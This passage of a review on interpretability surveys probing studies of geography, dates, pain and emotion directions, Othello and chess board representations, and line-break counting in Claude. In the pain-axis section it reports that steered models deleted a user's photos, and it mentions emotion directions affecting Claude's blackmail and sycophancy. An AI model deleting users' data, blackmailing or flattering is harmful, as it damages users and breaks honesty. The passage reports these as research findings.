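The associations can be indirect. In GloVe, the names of eastern places tend to be closer to words with British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", while western names are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine many such associations to estimate longitude.

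Processing inside Llama 2 makes a place's location easier to predict than it is from the input words alone. When Barenholtz averaged the model's own input vectors for each name, before any layer had processed them, the probe scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the static embeddings. By layer 24, it scored 0.88 for both. The network might achieve this gain by building a map, identifying the place or combining word associations more effectively.

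### Countries, centuries and the order within them

To find out what the extra accuracy consists of, Barenholtz predicted each place's coordinates from its true country alone. Every French place in the test set, for example, got the average coordinates of the French places in the training set. This puts Nice and Calais at the same point, but R² was still 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama 2's. Predicting each person's year of death from the correct century gave an R² that rounds to 1.00. At these scales, R² mostly measures whether a probe gets the country or century right.

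A map should also put places in the right order within a country. Barenholtz tested this by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlating the remainders. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia, and 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama 2. For dates within a century, no correlation in this comparison exceeded 0.12. He concludes that the language models improve on GloVe mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations would also improve. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people from one century share events and vocabulary.

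Another of his experiments suggests that Llama 2 contains more local geography than those correlations indicate. He removed from its activations everything that a linear model could predict from the country. A new probe trained on what remained could no longer locate places on the world map, but it ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe was trained on places from the whole world, where predicting the right country was enough for nearly all the available score, so using local detail could improve its score only slightly.

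Barenholtz also removed whatever the static word vectors could predict beyond the country. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 when he removed an equal amount of variation along random directions. The static word vectors therefore account for only part of Llama 2's ordering of places within countries. This is the strongest sign in the study that Llama 2 contains geographic information beyond the baseline, although richer text statistics might explain more of the ordering.

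In the harshest test, Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each continent. Every representation did worse than always guessing the average location. Llama 2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the probes were trained without the Americas, Llama 2's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees. Leaving out blocks of dates hurt the language models less. Llama 2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

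A linear probe might fail in these ways even if the network had an accurate map. A probe trained on almost no places in the Western Hemisphere has to extrapolate there, and longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific. But the failures weaken one argument for a world model, that its coordinates extend to places the probe wasn't trained on. They do extend to new places in countries the probe was trained on, but so do the static embeddings' coordinates.

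### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used similar methods to look for a representation of pain in 25 language models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They wrote 200 sentences, each followed by "I feel:". Half described pain, broadly defined to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other half were neutral or described things easily confused with pain, such as fear, anger and painless bodily sensations.

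The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls. The team also removed the main directions along which the controls differed from one another. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

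Barenholtz applied the same method to averaged word vectors. Tagliabue and colleagues responded in a revised version of their study with their own comparison using static embeddings, which is the source of the table's fourth and fifth rows.

| Test | Static word embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pain against controls, natural sentences (AUC) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain against controls, fixed sentence patterns (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
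| Pain against intense positive experiences (AUC) | 0.66–0.71 | Separated in all 25 models |
| Agreement between the directions from the two sets of sentences (cosine) | 0.14–0.30 | 0.61 |
| Harm to the model minus suffering of the user (standard deviations) | −0.44 to 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Steered model deletes the user's photos instead of doing nothing | Not applicable | 75%, against 13% for random directions |

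The first two rows show that word associations alone are enough to tell most descriptions of pain from the controls. Word associations also reproduce a result about the language models' pain and fear directions. The controls included fear sentences, so subtracting them removed part of what pain and fear share and made the two directions seem distinct, with a cosine of only 0.12. When the team measured both directions against neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. In GloVe, the same change raised it from 0.05 to 0.61.

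The fifth row is harder to explain by word associations. Tagliabue and colleagues used 420 short conversations in which the user mistreated the model, described their own suffering or talked about something else. Mistreatment moved the models' activations up the pain direction, while the user's suffering moved them down. The team then redirected the insults at the user, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This barely changes an average of word vectors, but it removed about half of the activations' rise above neutral conversations.

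The direction therefore depends on context, though what it tracks is less clear. Conversations about the user's physical pain, such as a migraine or a broken arm, scored lowest of all 21 kinds, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured the activations just as the model was about to reply, so their test can't separate the model's own pain from the pain of whoever is about to speak, including a character the model is playing.

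### What steering adds

Steering means adding a direction to a network's activations while it runs. A table of word vectors produces no behaviour, so it can't provide a baseline for steering. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to 25 models completing neutral sentences, every model's completions moved from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure. At high strengths, most models produced repetition or nonsense.

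They also gave fine-tuned versions of the Qwen 2.5 models a choice between two buttons, one that turned on a desk lamp and one that deleted the user's photos. Without steering, the 32-billion-weight model never chose to delete the photos. It did so 83% of the time when steered with the pain direction, compared with 10% for sadness, 8% for random directions and 7% for fear. Its accuracy on factual questions didn't change.

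This is good evidence that the direction can affect what a model does, but the effect doesn't look much like pain. An animal in pain will often work for relief. The steered model pressed a free button labelled as relieving its pain 56% of the time, down from 86% without steering. It also chose harmful buttons that offered no relief. When asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful one as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, so Tagliabue and colleagues don't read its choices as a preference for harm.

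The effects of adding a direction by steering may also differ from how the model normally uses that direction. Activation along the pain direction rises when users insult or gaslight a model, but in 140 such conversations without steering, the model never pressed the photo-deleting button in 560 first choices. The steering effects appeared only within a narrow range of strengths. At half the chosen strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, choices depended on which button came first.

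### Emotions in Claude

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. The prompt forbade the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so that the resulting directions would reflect the concept rather than the word. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over the other emotions' stories. They report that these directions generalise to new contexts and influence Claude's behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail or sycophancy. They call these "functional emotions" and don't claim that Claude feels anything.

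A story that is not allowed to name an emotion can still contain the words that usually accompany it. One of the team's examples of desperation is a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. A reader could guess the emotion from a list of the words in that story, and a probe trained on averaged word vectors might identify it too.

Barenholtz couldn't test this on the original stories because Anthropic had not released them, so he used 709 stories from an independent replication, which a Qwen model wrote from the same prompt for 12 emotions. On topics left out of training, averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. The vector for the emotion's name alone, with no training stories, identified it 28% to 33% of the time. On a set of Reddit comments, removing every comment that contained an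 emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUC by only about 0.01.

Decoding an emotion from stories that never name it is therefore weak evidence that a network has a concept of that emotion. But Barenholtz has no score for Claude on the same stories, so his results don't show how far Claude goes beyond word associations. He thinks better evidence would come from Sofroniew and colleagues' steering results and from their graded scenarios, in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same.

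Even a causal effect on behaviour may not amount to emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with how emotions function in animals and people, where they reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation together. Claude's features change its output, but the paper finds no sign that they have this coordinated effect. It also notes that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the features reported in Claude are consistent and separate.

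### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A baseline's score is hard to interpret without knowing how much room it leaves for improvement. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a common scale. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher. An analyst first specifies some simple information, such as the spelling of a name. The floor is the best score that anyone could reach from this information alone, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the network's full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

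(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For world places, Garg estimated a floor R² of 0.61 using runs of two to four letters from each name. The probe on the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.91. With a ceiling of 1, the probe covers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

The ceiling can change how we interpret a falling score. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task for which the ceiling can be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, the score for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about that quantity. The share of the headroom rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower score alone didn't show that the network's representation had deteriorated.

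Nobody can calculate the ceiling for a list of cities, because predicting their locations takes knowledge that the names don't contain. Garg sets it to 1 for the published language-model studies, which may understate the recovered share. Using the simple information better would raise the floor and reduce the share further. The percentages below are therefore approximate, and they are negative where the probe scored below the floor.

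| Names | Floor from spelling | Probe, Llama 2 7B / 70B | Share of headroom, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

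A baseline that uses only the spelling of names scores slightly higher on world places and historical figures than Barenholtz's averaged word vectors. It was trained only on names paired with coordinates or dates, not on a body of text. Some names include the location, such as "Iowa's Dallas County" in the US list. A baseline that combined spelling with word associations would probably score higher than one that used either alone.

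For world and US places, probes on Llama 2's activations close most of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score, so the activations contain a good deal of information about location that spelling doesn't. For New York, the probes do no better than the spelling baseline, which can use borough names and numbers. The New York scores can't support Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models might form maps of single cities.

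Garg also examined a 2023 study in which Marks and Tegmark found directions in Llama 2 that separate true statements from false ones. A classifier that saw only the wording did little better than chance on most of their lists of statements. But it scored 97% to 99% on the lists that compare the sizes of two numbers, so a high probe score on those lists is almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

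Transfer between topics is much better evidence. After training on the number comparisons, the published probes scored 97% on Spanish–English translations, while the wording classifier scored 49%. Nothing in the phrasing of the number statements could have helped with the translations. But transfer didn't always work. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, it scored 7% on the 13-billion-weight model. This far-below-chance score suggests that the probe tracked something about the numbers whose relation to truth reversed with the comparison, rather than truth itself.

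The weakest case concerned chatbot users. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2 Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's wording classifier reached 92% to 98% on the same conversations. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the texts were meant to reveal the answer. The probe scores therefore don't settle whether Llama 2 Chat represents its users. The wording classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama 2 Chat's, so it had partly learned one model's writing style.

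## Whether game-playing networks use the boards found inside them

Garg could only assume a ceiling for lists of cities, but in a board game the moves determine the position exactly, so the ceiling is known to be 1. Board games are also useful as a test because a network can learn from lists of moves without receiving a picture of the board. And because the rules determine which moves are legal on any board, an analyst who edits the board inside a network can calculate in advance how its output should change.

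Most of this work uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Working out the legal moves requires knowing each disc's current colour, which may have changed several times since it was placed.

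### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square that is empty at the start. The input doesn't indicate that the words refer to squares or which squares are neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games.

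The network's top choice was illegal 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time after training on random games. Memorisation can't explain this drop, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team retrained the network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The nonlinear probes' success therefore came mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned rather than from their own flexibility.

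### Editing one square

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe decoded a different board. They adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps, each in the direction that most raised the probe's score for the new state of one square. They repeated this at each layer from a middle one to the last, because later layers also use unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the original disc reappeared in the layer after the first edit, and only repeated edits made the change persist.

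The team illustrated the method by changing square E6 from white to black. The effect on legal moves is easiest to follow in a simplified position where it is black's turn and no other lines affect the two moves in question. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns.

| Line through E6 | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Row E: E4 black, E5 white, E6 edited, E7 empty | E7 is legal, because it traps E5 and E6 against E4 | E7 is illegal, because its neighbour E6 is now black |
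| Column 6: D6 empty, E6 edited, F6 white, G6 empty | G6 is illegal, because no black disc lies beyond F6 and E6 | G6 is legal, because it traps F6 against E6 |

If the network uses its internal board, its probability for E7 should fall and its probability for G6 should rise, even though the list of moves is the same.

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of this kind. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 tests, they edited the activations to match boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

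The impossible boards make this better evidence than Engels and colleagues' month swaps, because a lookup table with one entry per position would have no entry for a position that can't occur. The edits also bear on success relevance, since making the internal board less accurate made the network's moves wrong for the actual game.

The edits don't show whether the network uses any geometric arrangement of the squares. When the team plotted the probe weights for all the squares, the points formed a rough grid like the board. But a jumbled version of the grid also appeared for the untrained network, and changing one square's state doesn't test whether the distances between squares in the grid matter.

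### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's internal representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler, linear structure by changing the labels. Because the same network plays both sides in turn, they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels were black, white and empty.

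A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let o be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours. Let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = o × t

If the activation stores o and t along separate directions, a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, ao + bt + d, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The disc is black when o and t are both +1 or both −1, and white when they differ. The probe's outputs for the two black cases add up to 2d, as do its outputs for the two white cases. No choice of weights works, because 2d would have to be both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying o by t.

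A linear probe can still detect which squares are empty. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified all of them and assigned colours to the rest at random would score about 75%, as the linear colour probes did.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a single vector at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the activation, p is the probe's direction for the new state of the square, and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method did. Erasing a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

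Because both methods of editing work, the edits alone don't show which labels match the network's own coding. Its attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to the current one, provide better evidence. Some heads collect information only from moves by the player about to move, and others only from the opponent's moves. This is a natural way to compute ownership, and the pattern doesn't come from a probe's labels.

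The sceptics gave examples in which analysts' choices created structure, but here the natural choice of labels, black and white, hid it. If researchers had stopped at linear probes for those labels, Othello-GPT would have seemed to barely track the board.

### How much of the board simple information recovers

Any probe could get part of its score by detecting which squares players have used, without detecting which discs have flipped. Garg measured this by training classifiers on a summary of the moves that recorded, for each square, whether a disc had been placed there, which player placed it and how long ago. The summary amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The table compares Garg's own probes with these classifiers, using the same headroom formula as for cities.

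| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black, white or empty, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, theirs or empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The placement of discs is enough to explain the linear colour probe's score. The mine/theirs probe is much more informative, because any score above the baseline depends on flips. Garg's probes were trained on fewer examples than the original probes, which may be why the nonlinear probe scored lower than Li and colleagues' did.

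The floor contains no information about flips. A classifier that used rough rules to guess which discs had flipped would set a higher floor, and Othello-GPT might be using such rules.

### Many small rules

To track the board, an eight-layer transformer has to work out the effects of many moves at once. Replaying the game one move at a time, as a person normally would, would require a layer for each of up to 60 moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a version of Othello-GPT with only one layer.

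In 2024, Lin and colleagues argued that the network updates its internal board with a "bag of heuristics". Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one neuron from that work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. These squares are all in one column. The rule doesn't check whether the line ends in a disc that could trap the others, so it will sometimes be wrong.

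Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicted its activity from the state of the board, the latest move and the squares that had just flipped. Each tree applies a sequence of up to four yes-or-no tests, such as whether E2 is "mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal.

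The team then tested whether the neurons behave as the trees describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons associated with the first pattern, then compared positions containing only the first pattern with positions containing only the second. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in positions with the first pattern and 0.031 in positions with the second. For squares outside the central sixteen, the move lost at least 90% of its probability in 34% of positions with the first pattern and 8% of positions with the second.

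These neurons therefore help produce legal moves, but most moves kept much of their probability without them. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms must also contribute, and cite work on circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move without following such rules.

Late in the game, the network may not need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30, it often found the legal moves before the layer where a probe could first read all 64 squares correctly. They suggest that simpler clues may be enough by then, and note that an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. But editing the internal board in late positions still changed the moves as expected, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts that don't need all of it.

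### Other networks and other rules

The results above all come from small networks of nearly the same design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, on the same two collections of games. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top choice of move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Starting from a model pretrained on ordinary text often made the results worse.

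When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates on the same games rose to 3–6%. If errors on successive moves were independent, the rate would have stayed below about 0.2%. Evidently, a model that almost always predicts a legal next move won't necessarily keep making legal moves as the game continues.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. They report matching accuracies of up to 99%, even without paired examples, and regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide. The result shows that the structure isn't specific to one model design. But all the models learned from the same games, so they could have converged on the same heuristics rather than on a board.

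Changing the rules of the game is a better way to separate a board from a set of habits. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on equal mixtures of two games. Three of their games differ from ordinary Othello as follows:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.
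- In Iago, the rules are the same, but the words for the squares are scrambled.

A probe that Chawla and colleagues trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank almost as well as a probe trained on that game. The DelFlank result is more telling because the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 in the mixture of ordinary Othello and DelFlank, and the games have different rules for legal moves. Editing a disc to be "mine" should therefore have different consequences in the two games, and it largely did. This is hard to explain if the direction is only a step in computing legal Othello moves.

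The directions for Iago were almost perpendicular to those for ordinary Othello, with a similarity of 0.03. After the team rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98. Much of that rise came from the fitting itself, since shuffled directions reached 0.68 when rotated to fit. In a more demanding test, the team estimated a single rotation from one set of games and applied it to the network's activations for new games of ordinary Othello. Except when the team applied the rotation at the last layer, the network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, so the same structure had formed under both sets of names.

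A mixed network can also receive a list of moves that is legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but leaves a different board in each. Chawla and colleagues found that neurons in layer 4 mark the squares where the two boards would differ, and an attention head in layer 5 passes this information on. They could shift the network towards either game by steering this pathway. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, ordinary Othello's share of the probability rose from 48% to 68% when they steered one way and fell to 1% when they steered the other.

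The network didn't always keep two boards. After the first dozen moves, very few move lists are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank. On those lists, a probe read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network keeps an alternative board when training has made that useful.

### Chess networks that ignore a correct board

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) presents the main evidence against the view that networks use their internal boards. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, varying the games and the training method. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest collections of games chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

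The team then made each network play black against an opponent that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Networks trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in at least 97% of games. A network trained on 16 million human games did so in just under 40% of games from familiar openings, and in 86% of games that opened with 60 random moves.

These failures show that the networks hadn't fully learned the rules, but a network could track the board well and still misapply the rules. Balogh and Jelasity therefore examined the connection between the board and the moves in three ways.

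In the first test, the opponent chose moves that made a linear probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on the board the probe decoded, these moves should have caused many illegal replies. In all 12 networks trained on random games, they caused fewer illegal replies than randomly chosen moves did.

They also checked the board the probe decoded when this opponent did force an illegal move. In the networks trained on the largest collections, that board permitted the move in only 2% to 19% of cases. In the rest, the network played the illegal move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out.

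Finally, they compared the gradients of the probe's error and the move predictor's error. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase that error fastest. If the probe and the move predictor relied on the same parts of the activation, the two directions should be related. Their average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) was between 0.966 and 1.000, so they were almost perpendicular. Training a network to output the board as well as predict moves didn't bring the two directions closer, and it barely improved the network's play.

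The gradient result is weaker evidence against use than it seems, because the team measured gradients only at the last layer. In Othello-GPT, many of the neurons that detect legal moves are in layers 5 and 6, before the last layer. A chess network could also use its board in a middle layer to work out the moves, then carry the board and the moves forward in separate directions. The gradients at the last layer would then be perpendicular even though the moves had depended on the board. Editing the board at earlier layers, as was done in Othello-GPT, would test this directly.

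Even with that explanation, the illegal moves remain a problem. A network that outputs a move that is illegal on its own internal board isn't making full use of that board, whichever layers are involved. The Othello and chess results are compatible if networks use an internal board in most positions but also rely on shortcuts that can override it.

### Do local rules add up to a board?

Some philosophers describe Othello-GPT as having an internal board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a clear example of a network that updates an internal model as the world changes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that the edits confirm the board's causal role. The discovery of rule-based neurons raises the question of whether a collection of local rules can count as an internal board.

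One answer is that the rules are simply how the network maintains and reads its board. Many of the neurons that Singh and colleagues describe respond to conditions such as "C4 is mine and C5 is theirs", so they depend on information about individual squares. Othello's rule for legal moves also breaks down into local patterns. For example, a move to the corner A1 is legal exactly when at least one of 18 patterns is present. Each pattern is a run of one to six opposing discs followed by one's own disc, along the row, column or diagonal from A1. A network that checked all 18 would be following the rule perfectly. On this view, it doesn't matter that hundreds of small rules update the board, provided that the resulting board is accurate and guides the moves.

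The opposing answer is that a board is more than 64 separate facts. Someone with a board in mind can use it to answer any question about any legal position, whereas a set of heuristics works only where training has tuned it. The shortcuts in late Othello positions and the collapse of the chess networks after unusual openings fit heuristics better. Freeborn's term "fractured", which describes understanding made up of locally reliable pieces, would suit such a network.

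The two answers are partly about different claims. The edits give good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the state of each square, since its activations carry that information, its moves depend on it, and inserting a false value causes the corresponding mistakes. They give much less evidence of a structural representation, in which relations among the internal states stand for relations among the squares. The fact that C4 is next to C5 may be built into which squares each neuron responds to, without any matching distance between activations. No one has tested whether the network's moves depend on such distances, and the rough grid in the probe weights can't show that they do.

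If the network's heuristics sometimes fail, researchers could also study the errors that occur naturally. If the rule for A4 wrongly marked B4 as flipped, and the network then predicted moves that are legal only on that mistaken board, the error would show that the network relies on its internal board even when nobody has edited it.

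## Whether language models compute with the geometry found in them

Nobody has tested whether Othello-GPT's moves depend on distances between its activations for different squares, but researchers have come closer to such a test with language models, on tasks ranging from naming capital cities to deciding where a line of text should end. In each case, they have to rule out something like the lookup table for months, which would use each activation separately and ignore how the activations are arranged.

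### One vector for many capitals

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) showed that static word embeddings support a kind of arithmetic: subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris gives a difference that, when added to the vector for Italy, produces a vector close to the one for Rome. The analysts did the addition in that work, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that language models sometimes add such a vector themselves.

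Researchers applied the final step of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer version of GPT-2, early, after each layer, to see which word ranked highest at that point. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, "Poland" ranked highest in the middle layers, and "Warsaw" replaced it at layer 19. That layer's feedforward part, which processes each position in the text separately, caused the change by adding a vector to the activation.

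Merullo and colleagues then replaced the feedforward output in layers 18 to 23 with this vector while the model was reading nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free", which contains no hint about capitals. "Beijing" rose to first place among the model's predictions. Across the countries they tested, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, and it came first 21.3% of the time. A vector for capitalising words put the right answer first 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense did so 7.8% of the time.

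The vector for capitals had no real effect in about 37% of cases. In most of those cases the country's own name remained the top prediction, but sometimes an unrelated city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. The mechanism also seemed limited to one-to-one relations, and the models didn't need it when the prompt already contained the answer.

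The vector's success is hard to explain with a lookup table, because the table's entry for Poland would produce "Warsaw" for every country. But the vector can work without encoding much geography. A model scores words by dot products, so adding a vector changes a given word's score by roughly the same amount for every country. Suppose the activation for China gives "China" a score of 10, "Beijing" 6 and "Warsaw" 1, and the added vector raises every capital's score by 5. "Beijing" then has the highest score, 11. In the same way, "Warsaw" would score highest for Poland.

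The model therefore needs only a general push towards capitals and an activation for each country that already favours its capital. This uses the relation between a country's activation and its capital's, but it doesn't require the distances between countries to match anything. This account also fits the failures, which Merullo and colleagues attribute partly to countries that the model associates only weakly with their capitals.

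### Counting characters to break a line

A language model can use a whole curve in a more demanding way. Much of the text that models learn from has a fixed line width, so they have to predict where lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. One prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

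The model receives a list of word pieces without their lengths. It solves the problem in four steps.

Attention heads in the first two layers count the characters since the last line break by combining the lengths of the word pieces. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve that mostly fits into six dimensions. A linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985 despite the curve's twists. At each line break, a similar curve records the width of the line that just ended.

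**Comparing the count with the width.** An attention head decides how strongly to draw on an earlier position by transforming the two activations and taking their dot product. A simplified version with circles shows how this can measure a gap. Put count i at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees, and let the head rotate the counts forward by 16 degrees. If all the vectors have length 1, the dot product is

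cos(2(k − i) − 16)

with the angle in degrees. This is highest when k − i = 8, so the head responds most strongly when eight characters remain. It does so for a count of 42 on a 50-character line and for a count of 92 on a 100-character line. If the count and the width were single numbers instead, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak at any particular gap.

Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation in the real heads. Before the transformation, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside one of the heads, the similarity between each count and a slightly larger width was close to 1. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

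One head responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so its output doesn't distinguish them. The model measures the gap precisely by using several heads with different offsets, whose combined output gives a different position for each number of remaining characters.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

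The team also intervened on the count by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters from the model's activations on the prompt about aluminum and adding the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line. When they removed the six-dimensional space of counts, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next.

The rotation is the evidence that the model uses relations, because it lines up a range of counts with slightly larger widths, and the head's response depends on the difference between count and width. Changing the count alone would not rule out a lookup table. These findings come close to satisfying Williams's test of causal sensitivity. The account is incomplete, since Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words made of several pieces.

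### Moving around the circle of days

If Claude can compare positions on a curve, other models might do calendar arithmetic by rotating around the circle of days or months. The swaps by Engels and colleagues are consistent with this, but also with a lookup table. The team also tested positions that no real day occupies, by moving Mistral 7B's activation for the weekday to points on a grid of 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

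Either rotation or a lookup table that chose the nearest stored day would produce this result. When seven points are equally spaced around a circle, the angle alone determines which is nearest to any position other than the centre. The experiment shows that Mistral reads the day from the angle, but not how it then adds two days.

Engels and colleagues also repeated the swaps using the plane that their sparse autoencoder had found, and the results make it less likely that the effect depends on labels. In layer 8, these swaps favoured the new answer over the old one by 2.01 points on the model's scoring scale, compared with 2.58 for the labelled probe. When the team applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still favoured the new answer by 2.32 points, while the labelled probe's plane had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the circle, even if it doesn't calculate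 by rotation.

### Base-10 addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B does calendar and clock arithmetic. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. The model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly when the amount added was at most one full cycle.

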